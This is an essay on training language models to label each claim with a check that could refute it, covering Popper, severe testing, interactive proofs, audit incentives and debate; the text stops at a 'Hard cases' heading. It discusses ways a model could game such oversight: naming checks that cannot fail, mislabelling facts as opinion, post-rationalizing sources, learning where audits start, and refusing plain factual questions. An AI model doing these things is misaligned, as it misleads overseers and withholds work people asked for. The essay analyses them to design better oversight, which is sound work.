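# Training language models to label each claim with the check that could refute it

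## What it means to label a claim with its check

A check label is a note that a language model attaches to one of its own claims. It describes a check that could refute the claim and the result that would refute it. If no such check exists, as with an opinion about what a city ought to do, the model writes that instead. The proposal is to train language models to write one of these notes for every claim they make.

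Labels are appealing because they could reduce the work of oversight. An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, has to decide whether to accept what a model produces. At present the overseer gets fluent prose in which a date from a public record, a guess about causes and a piece of advice all sound equally sure, and has to work out how to test each sentence before testing any of them. With labels, the model would do that first step, but it could also get the labels wrong. A false sentence with a plausible label may fool an overseer more easily than the same sentence without one, so labeling might only move falsehoods from the text into the labels.

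A label has four fields. The first restates the claim as a short sentence that makes sense on its own, which often means dividing a longer sentence (claim splitting). The second gives the kind of check: look up a source, match a quotation against the original, run a program, check a proof, make an observation, wait for an event, or none. The third gives the result that would refute the claim. The fourth estimates the money, working time or waiting the check would require, so that an overseer with limited time can choose which checks to do.

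### An invented example

Suppose a model writes five sentences about cycle lanes in a city. The city is fictitious, and so are all the figures.

| Claim | Kind of check | Result that would refute it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the lanes on 14 March 2023. | Look up a source: the council's minutes | The minutes put the vote on another day, or the full minutes for 14 March contain no such vote | Five minutes |
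| Injuries on the streets with lanes fell 18% in a year, from 250 to 205. | Look up a source (police collision records), then run a program for the percentage | The records give other counts, or the percentage comes out different | Half an hour |
| The lanes caused the fall. | Make an observation: compare these streets with similar streets that have no lanes, before and after | Injuries fell about as much on the other streets, or were already falling as fast before the lanes opened | Several weeks of an analyst's time |
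| Traffic will drop 5% by 2028. | Wait for an event: the city's 2028 traffic count | The 2028 count is less than 5% below the 2025 count | About two years, then a few minutes |
| The council should extend the lanes. | None | None; the factual premises have labels of their own | Nothing for the judgement itself |

Even the easy first row takes some care, because the label has to specify in advance whether missing evidence counts against the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which turns what a language model has memorised into encyclopedia articles and then fact-checks them, treats a claim as refuted only if evidence contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, it is only "insufficient". That rule is surely right for a newspaper archive. But the complete minutes of a meeting would have to include any vote held there, so if they don't mention one, that counts against a claim that a vote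 took place.

The injury figures show how a label can name a real check and still miss the likely error. The arithmetic is correct, since 250 minus 205 is 45, which is 18% of 250, but it would be correct even if the model had made up both counts. If the label named only "run a program", the overseer would run a check that the sentence is bound to pass. The counts are more likely to be wrong, and they need to be checked against the police records.

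The label for the causal claim uses a method from economics and medicine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how researchers look for an effect where the proposed cause could not have produced one. If injuries were already dropping before the lanes existed, something else was probably reducing them. The fall could also be due to chance. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the difference between yearly counts of 250 and 205 has a standard deviation of about 21 (the square root of 250 + 205), so a fall of 45 is only a little over two standard deviations. Councils also tend to build lanes where the previous year was bad, so the next year is likely to be better whatever they build. Any of these comparisons could seriously weaken the claim that the lanes caused the fall, though no single one could prove it.

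The forecast is too vague to refute as it stands, because it does not specify which traffic it means or what level that traffic will be 5% below. The label supplies a baseline year and a count, which reveals an omission that a reader might have missed. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on factual accuracy in long answers, counts assertions about the past and present as verifiable but excludes speculation about the future unless the claim states its condition. A check label can include more forecasts, since it has a field to show that a check requires waiting.

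No observation could refute the recommendation to extend the lanes, because "should" depends on how much the council values safety compared with road space and money. But the recommendation still rests on factual assumptions: that the lanes reduced injuries, that they would do the same on other streets, and that an extension would cost a tolerable amount. The first is the causal claim in the third row. The other two are not in the model's five sentences, so a good label would state them and give each its own check. If the causal claim fails, the recommendation loses its main support but does not become false, because the council might still want the lanes for cleaner air.

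### Why the label names a refuting check

Asking the model for a source that backs each claim would be simpler, but backing is easy to find. Karl Popper's lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) gives an example. In 1919 Popper described a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who at once explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience of such cases. Popper replied that it was presumably now a thousand-and-one-fold. Adler's theory fitted every case because no case could contradict it. By contrast, the eclipse photographs of 1919 could have refuted Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted that starlight would bend by a certain amount near the sun.

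A model with a search engine is in a position similar to Adler's, because it can find a page that agrees with almost any claim. Popper's remedy was to state in advance what would count as a refutation, which is why the label has a third field. Without that field, someone defending a failed claim can always reinterpret it. For example, if traffic turns out to be higher in 2028, they could say that "traffic" meant only lorries.

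In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper based the preference for refutation on logic. No number of observed cases entails a universal statement, but a single contrary case contradicts it. This argument applies to universal claims such as "cycle lanes reduce injuries everywhere", but none of the five sentences is universal. The council's minutes can establish the date of the vote about as firmly as they can refute it. Refutation is also less conclusive in practice than in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that an apparent counter-instance may come from biased observation or faulty measurement. For instance, the police might have changed how they record injuries.

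Popper also gives a reason not to treat the label "none" as a fault. He proposed falsifiability as a way to separate empirical science from non-science, and denied that it was a test of meaning. A sentence that no observation could refute may still be meaningful, and may matter more to the reader than any other.

For particular claims, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives the better argument, which turns Popper's idea into a requirement on tests. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a claim. The claim must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Citing a supporting source meets the first condition but may not meet the second. A local newspaper that copied the injury figures from the council's press release would agree with the release whether or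 not the figures were right.

Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) describes a case where the check on a model could hardly fail. Researchers at Duke University had a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient, and over 100 patients signed up for trials that relied on it. The usual check on such a model is to try it on data that wasn't used to build it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and dropped more than half of the original ones. When outside researchers kept the test data properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance.

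Mayo's second condition lets us define a refuting check as a procedure that would probably give a different result if the claim were false. Some Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's account. They hold that once the data are in, only the probability of those data under the rival hypotheses matters, not the severity of the test. This disagreement matters less for labels because it is about how to weigh a result after a check has been run, whereas an overseer reading a label is still deciding which check to run.

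An overseer could easily confuse the severity of a check, however, with the probability that a claim which passes it is true. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how well checks that take little compute catch the errors of small language models. On one set of programming problems, the public tests caught 87.9% of one model's wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong, because the model failed most of the problems. These figures imply that about 94 of every 100 programs were wrong and that the tests missed some 11 of those, while only 6 programs were right. When the same model looked for mistakes in its own answers to olympiad mathematics problems, it caught only 12.5% of the wrong ones, so passing that check is very weak evidence that an answer is right. Failures were far more informative. A program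 that failed a public test was certainly wrong, and when the model found fault with a mathematics answer, it was right about 96% of the time.

### Three questions that come apart

We can judge a labeled claim by whether it is true, whether the named check could expose it if it were false, and whether the label reflects what the model relied on. These criteria are easy to confuse because a careful human writer usually satisfies all three at once, but a model may satisfy only some of them.

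In the council vote example, the model might produce the right date from memory and then name minutes it never opened. The claim is true and the minutes are a good check, but the label misrepresents where the date came from. Researchers call this post-rationalization, which means writing the answer first and attaching a suitable source afterwards. The model might also copy a wrong date from a blog and name the blog. The label then correctly identifies the model's source, but the claim is false and rereading the blog won't reveal the error.

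The model's actual source hardly matters to an overseer who plans to run the check, since comparing the date with the minutes will reveal an error wherever the model got it. The source matters a great deal to an overseer who cannot run every check and takes the label as a sign that the model researched the claim, and most overseers will be in that position most of the time.

### How a model could learn to write labels

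Developers have a few standard ways to change what a trained model does. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, which here would contain good labels, and becomes more likely to write similar answers. In preference tuning, people (or a model standing in for them) pick the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they pick.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no example answers to imitate. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this works: mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database. In other areas, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.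 In the version that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, the judge checks whether the answer meets each criterion on a list, and the reward is a weighted total of the results.

All of these are open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Learned graders are especially exposed because, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), they are approximations whose flaws the model can find. But a fixed program can have flaws too. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a case closely related to labels, in which a model is asked whether a short program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer, but no test can confirm the answer "correct". Suppose the model receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct",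 which is not checked, and *r* for giving an input that reveals a bug, which it finds with probability *p*. On a buggy program, the honest attempt then gets an average reward of *pr*, while the bluff always gets *b*. To a first approximation, training favours honesty only if *pr* is greater than *b*.

The label "none" is an unchecked verdict of this sort. A claim with no check can't fail one, so penalizing failed checks encourages a model to present shaky facts as matters of opinion. It also encourages the model to name checks that always pass, like the percentage in the injury claim. A trainer could test the labels by making a claim false, for example by changing the date of the vote to 15 March, and seeing whether the named check now fails. That is feasible for dates and programs, but each test of the causal claim would take weeks, so the trainer would probably fall back on a judge.

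### What exists so far

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, the closest thing to a working system of check labels. It is built for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email search. The model tags each claim by where it came from, such as a tool's output, an inference, an outside source or the absence of results, and each tag has its own check. If the model reports three emails from Alice, software compares that number with a signed record of the search, which the model cannot forge. In a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained planted errors, the system caught 91% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean scenarios.

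These results are good, but the task is narrow, and planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The tags have no field for a result that would refute the claim. Every claim without tool evidence is tagged "ungrounded", whether it is a fact from memory or an opinion. About 71% of the claims with that tag were correct, so it doesn't help much in deciding what to believe. The models write the tags because a prompt asks them to, not because they were trained to, and compliance ranges from 85 to 92% across models. Basu also concedes that a systematically dishonest model could tag everything as tool output.

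Other projects have built parts of this approach. *MOF-VERIFY* (2026) sends different claims about a class of porous crystals to different checks, such as a comparison with a deposited structure, a reading of the cited paper or a computation, but its designers decided which claims go to which check. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to break a claim into parts, sort the parts by type and write a question to test each. The model doesn't make the claims itself, so it gains or loses nothing by whether they hold up. A forum post, *Operationalized Integrity Principles*, proposes that evaluators tag each claim in an answer by type, such as empirical, causal, predictive or normative, but this too happens after the claims are made. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a machine-learning paper, comes with a ledger of its own claims. A script traces every measured or computed figure to a recorded value,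 and the final version fails the script's check if any claim is still only planned. This is close to the spirit of check labels, but it covers only one paper, whose figures a script can trace.

Nobody appears to have run a full test, which would train a model to write all four fields for claims of every kind, run enough of the named checks to catch bad labels, and then give labelled and unlabelled answers to overseers with the same amount of time. The available evidence is narrower. Researchers can calculate in theory what a check is worth, given assumptions about how good it is. Measurements of claim splitting cover only the first field, and training with citations mostly covers looking up a source. Experiments with programs and formal proofs have the firmest checks but the least ordinary prose. Other experiments test whether a citation shows what the model used, and whether rewards for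 honesty produce honest labels or more convincing dishonest ones. Studies of human checkers usually give people labels that somebody else designed, and records of deployed systems lack controlled comparisons.

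## What theory says about the value and cost of a check

An overseer who has a check that could refute a claim must still decide how many checks to run before accepting the claim, and how far to trust the outcome if some of them go wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats this as an interactive proof, a problem from theoretical computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier decides by asking questions and checking the answers. In the paper, the prover is a language model that is assumed to have unlimited computing power, and the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

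### A strong prover and a fallible checker

A review is sound if it rarely accepts a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. It is complete if it usually accepts a true claim from an honest model. A review that rejected every claim would be sound but useless, so a review needs a target for each kind of error.

The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organizer turns the claim into a list of *J* requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organizer then picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*. Nothing the model says can lower that probability, because the organizer wrote the list before the conversation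 and the records don't change.

One pass is weak evidence when *J* is large, so the organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pass, the organizer divides the score by the highest probability with which a false claim could have passed. The organizer rejects the claim after a single failure and accepts it once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If *δ* is 5%, the claim needs a score of 20. A false claim's score can't grow on average, since the possible loss from failing at least cancels the gain from passing. Because the score also starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers.

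The guarantee requires many checks. With 100 requirements and an organizer who carries out 90% of checks correctly, each check is guaranteed only a 0.9% chance of exposing a conflict, and acceptance takes 332 passes in a row. If the organizer draws at random in only about one round in five and spends the rest on entries that look suspicious, the number rises to 1,663, because only the random draws count toward the guarantee. Checking all 100 requirements once without error would establish whether there is a conflict. Random draws take more checks partly because they can land on the same requirement twice.

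Each extra check also raises the risk of rejecting a true claim, because the model may fail to give an adequate answer or the person may check it incorrectly. If each check has a 90% chance of going right, the chance of getting through 332 checks without a mistake is less than one in a trillion. A review therefore needs enough checks to reject false claims (soundness) but few enough to accept true ones (completeness). In one of the paper's examples, a correctly run check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the person runs about 98% of checks correctly. A review of 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. For the 100-requirement schedule, no length meets both a 5% target for false acceptances and a 20% target for false rejections.

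These results depend on the theory's assumed bounds on three rates: how often a correctly run check passes a false claim, how often the person runs a check correctly, and how often an honest model answers adequately. The first bound follows from the structure of the schedule. The other two need evidence about people and models. They must hold after any conversation, including one where the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check, so an average success rate among volunteers would not establish them.

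The assumed numbers can decide which kind of check looks best. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare two ways for a person to verify the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. Redoing the whole multiplication is an exact check, but under their assumptions about effort and mental load, the person makes enough mistakes to accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five quick random tests, each of which a wrong product passes at most half the time, reduce that to 3.3%, which meets the 5% target, and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. This suggests that a label should sometimes name several small checks instead of one exhaustive check. But halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication lowers the 6.2% to 3.4%, which also meets the target.

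Experiments with models as checkers give a rough idea of what happens without such bounds. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend an answer while a second challenged it, and they concede that the formal guarantees do not carry over to off-the-shelf models. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong first answers from a stronger model and 101 of 151 right ones. On a harder expert exam, its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right, since it accepted 134 of 417 wrong first answers and 24 of 96 right ones.

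The schedule example works because the organizer wrote the list of requirements. A labelling model writes the claims and also names the checks, so nothing guarantees that a named check has even a 1/*J* chance of exposing an error.

### How many claims to check

Suppose for now that every named check is perfect. An answer contains 40 labelled claims, 2 of them false, and the overseer checks 10 at random. The chance of missing both false claims is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 31 checks, which bring it to (9 × 8)/(40 × 39), or about 4.6%. To have a 95% chance of finding both false claims, rather than at least one, the overseer must check 39 of the 40.

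Sampling is much better at detecting a generally unreliable answer. If 10 of the 40 claims were false, 10 random checks would miss all of them only 3.5% of the time. An overseer can therefore find out with a few checks whether a model is careless, but would need many more to reliably catch one or two errors from a mostly careful model.

More checks are needed if each one is imperfect. If a check catches a false claim 80% of the time, 31 checks miss both errors with a probability of about 14%, and it takes 39 checks to get below 5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for company audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency. Three yearly audits raise that to about 69%. The paper recommends improving detection or targeting rather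 than adding auditors. On these figures, though, perfect detection would raise the 32% only to 40%, while inspecting twice as many controls would raise it to 64%. Better detection is therefore preferable only if it costs less than inspecting more controls, which may well be the case if software does the checking.

Whether a few missed errors matter depends on what the overseer wants to conclude. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a verifier needs only spot checks if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the underlying answers are wrong. Suppose a report's conclusion would survive errors in any 5% of its claims. If more than 5% are wrong, 59 random checks will find an error at least 95% of the time, however long the report is. But if the conclusion depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. The recommendation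 to extend the cycle lanes is fragile in this way, since most of its support comes from the single claim that the lanes reduced injuries.

### When a penalty makes honesty pay

In training, an audit doesn't have to find every false claim if the risk of an audit discourages the model from making them. Suppose the trainer audits a share *a* of the labels by running the named checks. An audit exposes a false claim with probability *d*, and the model then loses *P*. Let *g* be the extra reward a false claim earns over the honest alternative, which might be a vaguer claim or an admission of ignorance. The expected penalty is *a·d·P*, so honesty pays when

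*a · d · P > g*

If the trainer audits 10% of labels and an audit catches 80% of false claims, the penalty *P* must be more than 12.5 times the gain. *P* includes any reward the model forfeits when caught. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) splits *P* into the forfeited gain *V* and a further loss *L*. If lying and honesty take equal effort, misreporting stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection times (*V* + *L*) reaches *V*, which is the same condition. For a sense of scale, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) cites China's fines for unlicensed exports of five to ten times the illicit turnover. If we count the whole turnover as the gain, the higher fine deters an exporter who expects to be caught more than one time in ten.

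According to this formula, only the product of the audit rate and the penalty matters, so rare audits with huge penalties should work as well as frequent audits with small ones. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this in reinforcement learning with models of one to two billion parameters. An audit replaced a learned grader's score with a more trustworthy one and penalized the model if the grader's score had been inflated. They varied the audit rate from 2% to 20% while keeping the expected penalty constant. Independent judges compared the trained model's answers with those it gave after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. They preferred the later answers 71.4% of the time with frequent, mild audits, but only 67.2% with rare, severe ones, barely more than the 66.6% with no audits. Part of the reason seems to be that a rare, enormous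 penalty dominates the training update in which it occurs. Someone training a model to label claims therefore can't make up for a low audit rate just by raising *P*.

In the same experiments, one of the cheap graders favoured responses that looked diligent. Two models trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. A reward for naming checks could easily produce the same behaviour.

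The formula also assumes that the audits happen. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a paper on economic regulation, points out that a regulator who expects honest reports has no reason to pay for an audit, so the regulator must commit to the audit rate in advance. Without that commitment, the two sides play what economists call an inspection game, in which a larger penalty doesn't reduce lying. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this result to AI oversight. The auditor audits just often enough to make lying break even, at *a = g/(d·P)*, so a larger penalty means fewer audits. The model lies just often enough to make an audit worthwhile, and that rate doesn't depend on *P*. A developer can commit to an audit rate by writing it into the training code, but an overseer who reads labels every day and finds nearly all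 of them accurate will be tempted to stop checking.

### When the model chooses the check

So far *d* has been fixed, but a model that names its own checks can choose it. If the model invents the injury counts and names only the arithmetic as the check, every audit passes and *d* is zero. Then no penalty helps, because *a·d·P* is zero however large *P* is.

One remedy is for the trainer to take a random sample of claims, ignore their labels, and test each claim in whatever way seems most likely to expose an error. The model's choice of label then has no effect on *d*. The trainer loses the labor that the label was supposed to save, but only for the sampled claims. The trainer can also test the label by running the named check. If the claim passes that check but fails the trainer's own, the label was bad.

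The sample of claims to check has to be random with respect to their labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied reports in which a model rates how much each factor in its input influenced its answer. The auditor can test only some of the ratings, and a natural policy is to test the factors that the model rates as important. This policy gives the model a reason to rate factors as unimportant, because each test is noisy and reduces the model's reward somewhat even when the rating is right. A simulated agent that maximized its reward suppressed 37% of the factors under this policy. When the auditor set aside 10% of the testing budget for tests chosen without regard to the ratings, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models followed the same incentives when the researchers showed them the payoffs,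 but much less reliably when they had to work the payoffs out.

For check labels, the equivalent of "unimportant" is "none". Some audits must therefore cover claims labelled "none", and in those the auditor has to look for a check that the model failed to name. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* lets the auditor set a different audit rate for each type of report. The rate for "none" should probably be high, because *d* is low when the auditor has to find the check unaided.

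The other remedy is to grade *d* itself. Suppose the trainer applies a penalty of *w*·(1 − *d*) to each label, so that the penalty is *w* for a check that can't fail and zero for a check that always catches an error. A false claim then earns *g* and incurs an average total penalty of *w*·(1 − *d*) + *a·d·P*. This penalty is a weighted average of *w* and *a·P*, so it can't fall below the smaller of the two. If both are larger than *g*, the average penalty for a false claim exceeds its gain whichever check the model chooses.

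This is harder in practice than in the algebra, for two reasons. First, the trainer has to measure *d*, for instance with planted errors. If a check catches all 14 of 14 planted errors, the trainer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least about 80% of errors of that kind, and the model's own errors may be of another kind. Second, the penalty also applies to true claims that have no strong check. The model would be penalized for claiming that the lanes caused the fall in injuries even if the claim were true and carefully labelled, so it would learn to leave such claims out. A trainer could instead compare each label with the best check available for that claim, but would first need someone to find that check.

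### What a label costs its reader

Without a label, an overseer spends time *f* finding a check for a claim and time *t* running it. With a label, the overseer spends time *r* reading it and judging whether the named check could fail, and still spends *t* running the check, so the label saves *f* − *r*.

How much that matters depends on *t*. Suppose a reader needs four minutes to work out that the council's minutes would settle the date of the vote, one minute to read a label that names them, and five minutes to look the date up. The label cuts the job from nine minutes to six. But if the reader needs an hour to think of comparing the streets with similar streets elsewhere, and three weeks to make the comparison, the label saves less than 1% of the work. Labels help most with claims that are quick to test once someone has worked out how.

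Bad labels reduce the time saved. If the overseer rejects a share *b* of the labels and has to find another check for those claims, the average time per claim is *r* + *b·f* + *t*, and labels save time only if *r* is less than (1 − *b*)·*f*. Reading labels for claims that the overseer never checks also takes time. Someone who reads all 40 labels to choose 10 claims takes 40*r* to save 10*f*, so the labels save time only if reading one takes less than a quarter of the time needed to find a check.

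An overseer can keep *r* small by skimming, but judging whether a check could fail is the part of the reading that protects them. If they skip it, they may run a check that was bound to pass and become more confident in a false claim. Any time saved must therefore be weighed against the errors missed. Only measurements on people can show how long careful reading takes.

### Where to spend a limited budget

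Most overseers can't run every check, so they need a rule for choosing. If a claim is false with probability *p* and would do harm *H* if left uncorrected, a check that catches errors with probability *d* is worth *p·d·H*. An overseer short of time should start with the checks that are worth the most per minute, *p·d·H/t*, where *t* is the number of minutes the check takes. The injury counts might come before the date of the vote, even though they take six times as long to check, because a wrong count would undermine the whole argument and a wrong date would hardly matter.

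A label's fields supply estimates of *t* and some idea of *d*, which makes this rule easier to apply but also easy to exploit. A model can push a doubtful claim down the overseer's list by overstating the effort needed to check it.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) offers some protection against this kind of blind spot. Its algorithm uses several unreliable checkers that take few resources to run and one source of the truth that takes many. For each answer, it picks a checker at random, favoring those that have done well so far. It accepts the answer if the checker's score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and consults the source of the truth if the score falls in between. It also consults that source on a small random share of the answers it has accepted or rejected. Without these random checks, nothing would correct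 a checker that gave high scores to wrong answers or low scores to right ones. The algorithm uses the results to adjust the cut-off scores, and Hajihashemi and Shen prove bounds on how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, even if the questions change over time.

Random audits compare well with targeted ones in training too. Wang and colleagues audited only the answers on which two cheap graders disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Per audit, this improved the model about as much as auditing at random. As the model changed, the share of answers audited rose from 5% to 8.2%, which was more than planned. Answers also clustered slightly just below the threshold. The clustering was small enough to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the model were learning where the audits start.

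### What an opponent would add

In all of these schemes a single model makes the claims. In the simplest version, which researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge questions it and then decides. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. A labelled answer is closer to consultancy, since the model that makes the claim also chooses the evidence used to judge it.

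People seem to judge better after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no real difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy rising from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and falling from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

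These comparisons probably overstate debate's advantage. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that consultancy can look artificially weak when the model must defend something it would not endorse. A model that labels its own claims normally chooses what to say, so the fairer comparison is with open consultancy, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), where the consultant picks its own side. That paper also recounts an earlier finding, directly relevant to labels, that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

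The benefits of debate are less clear when the judge is a model. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%. An adversarial format may not suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

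Debate is attractive in theory because the opponent finds the error and the judge only has to look at it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one model writes out every step of a computation, the other flags one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, most of which identify the disputed step. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. In the conference example, an opponent who spotted the conflict could name it, and the organizer would need one comparison instead of 332 random draws.

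An opponent could do the same for check labels. It could run the named check and report a failure, or challenge the label by producing a false version of the claim that would pass the same check. Against the injury claim, it might offer "injuries fell 18%, from 500 to 410", which also passes the arithmetic, and the judge would see that the arithmetic can't distinguish real counts from invented ones. If the label is "none", the opponent could name a check that the model left out. Each objection gives the judge one specific thing to examine and addresses the model's control over *d*, which penalties can't correct.

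An opponent would also change the deterrence condition because, as a model, it can examine every label, not only the audited share. If it finds the fault in a false claim or its label with probability *o*, and the judge upholds a sound objection with probability *j*, honesty yields the higher expected reward when *o·j·P > g*. To stop the opponent from flooding the judge with weak objections, the trainer can reward it by *R* for each objection upheld and penalize it by *C* for each one dismissed. The opponent then gains on average from objecting only if its chance of success is above *C*/(*R* + *C*), which is one half when *R* = *C*.

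This depends on conditions that may fail. Chen and colleagues stress that debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. An opponent built from the same model may have learned the same falsehoods, so its failure to object is weak evidence that a claim is true. A dishonest model can also construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. And some objections can't be settled quickly. If the objection is that the comparison streets in the cycle-lane study were badly chosen, the judge may need another few weeks of an analyst's time to check it.

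## Value judgements and other statements without a decisive check

An opponent can object to the label "none" by naming a check that the model left out. To rule on that objection, a judge has to know which statements lack a check. Value judgements are the standard example, but philosophers disagree about why these judgements lack one. Many everyday sentences also mix a value judgement with claims that a check could refute.

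### Why value judgements get their own mark

David Hume gave the classic reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality begin with what is the case and then, without explanation, switch to what ought to be. On the usual reading of this passage, purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Suppose an overseer has confirmed that the cycle lanes reduced injuries, that an extension would do the same, and that it would cost two million euros. To conclude that the council should build the extension, the overseer needs a further premise, such as "preventing these injuries is worth two million euros", which none of those checks tests.

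In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if some observation could count for or against it. On this view, moral sentences meet neither condition, so they express the speaker's attitude and are neither true nor false. Telling a thief "you acted wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would, but adds no fact about the theft. If Ayer is right, a model cannot name a check that could refute a moral sentence, because the sentence makes no claim.

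The mark doesn't depend on Ayer's theory. On Popper's view, an untestable statement can still have meaning. A model can therefore mark "the council should extend the lanes" as having no check and still argue for it, and the overseer can still judge the argument.

### Objections, and a narrower label

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly. His argument relies partly on words such as "cruel" and "reckless", which philosophers call thick because they describe and evaluate at once. A historian may write that a king was cruel and that his cruelty provoked a rebellion. Here "cruel" helps to explain an event, and court records can provide evidence for or against using the word. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that such a word could be divided into a neutral description and a condemnation. Putnam replied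 that we have no neutral description with the right meaning. "Deliberately causing great suffering" does not mean the same as "cruel", because surgeons did that before anaesthetics and were not usually cruel.

Putnam also pointed out that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. An analyst who compares streets with and without cycle lanes has to judge which streets are similar enough to compare, so even a claim with a good check involves some judgement.

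Moral realists, who believe that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks, have a different objection. To a realist, "slavery is wrong" is as true as any fact of chemistry. Marking it "unverifiable" or "opinion" implies that there is nothing to get right, which is Ayer's view and is still disputed. Realists can add that moral claims can, in some sense, be tested. For example, the principle that lying is always wrong can be tested against the case of a murderer who asks where the victim is hiding, where lying seems right.

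A narrower label, "no agreed check", avoids most of these problems. It means that there is no procedure both sides would accept in advance as settling the question. Hume's extra premise about the two million euros and Ayer's moral sentence both fit that description. A realist can accept the label too, because it leaves open whether the claim is true. Slavery was wrong in 1850, even though there was no test that both slaveholders and abolitionists would have accepted. The case of the murderer at the door doesn't settle the question about lying either, because Kant considered it and kept the principle.

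Thick terms such as "cruel" are harder, but a check label only needs one result that would count against the claim, not a full translation of the word. Most people would stop calling a king cruel if the records showed that his massacres never happened. "Reckless" works the same way. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Evidence that a driver didn't know of the risk would refute the charge, but whether a risk is unjustifiable remains for the jury to judge.

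The weak point of the narrower label is the word "agreed". If any dissenter could rule out a check, claims about the age of the Earth would have no agreed check. The label should therefore depend on whether people who know the subject agree on the method, and somebody has to decide who those people are. The label also covers claims whose evidence has vanished, such as whether Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday. A model should give its reason for the label, because the overseer will treat value judgements differently from claims whose evidence is lost. A value judgement may be worth making without a check, but a model that asserts a fact nobody could know has made it up.

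### Hard cases

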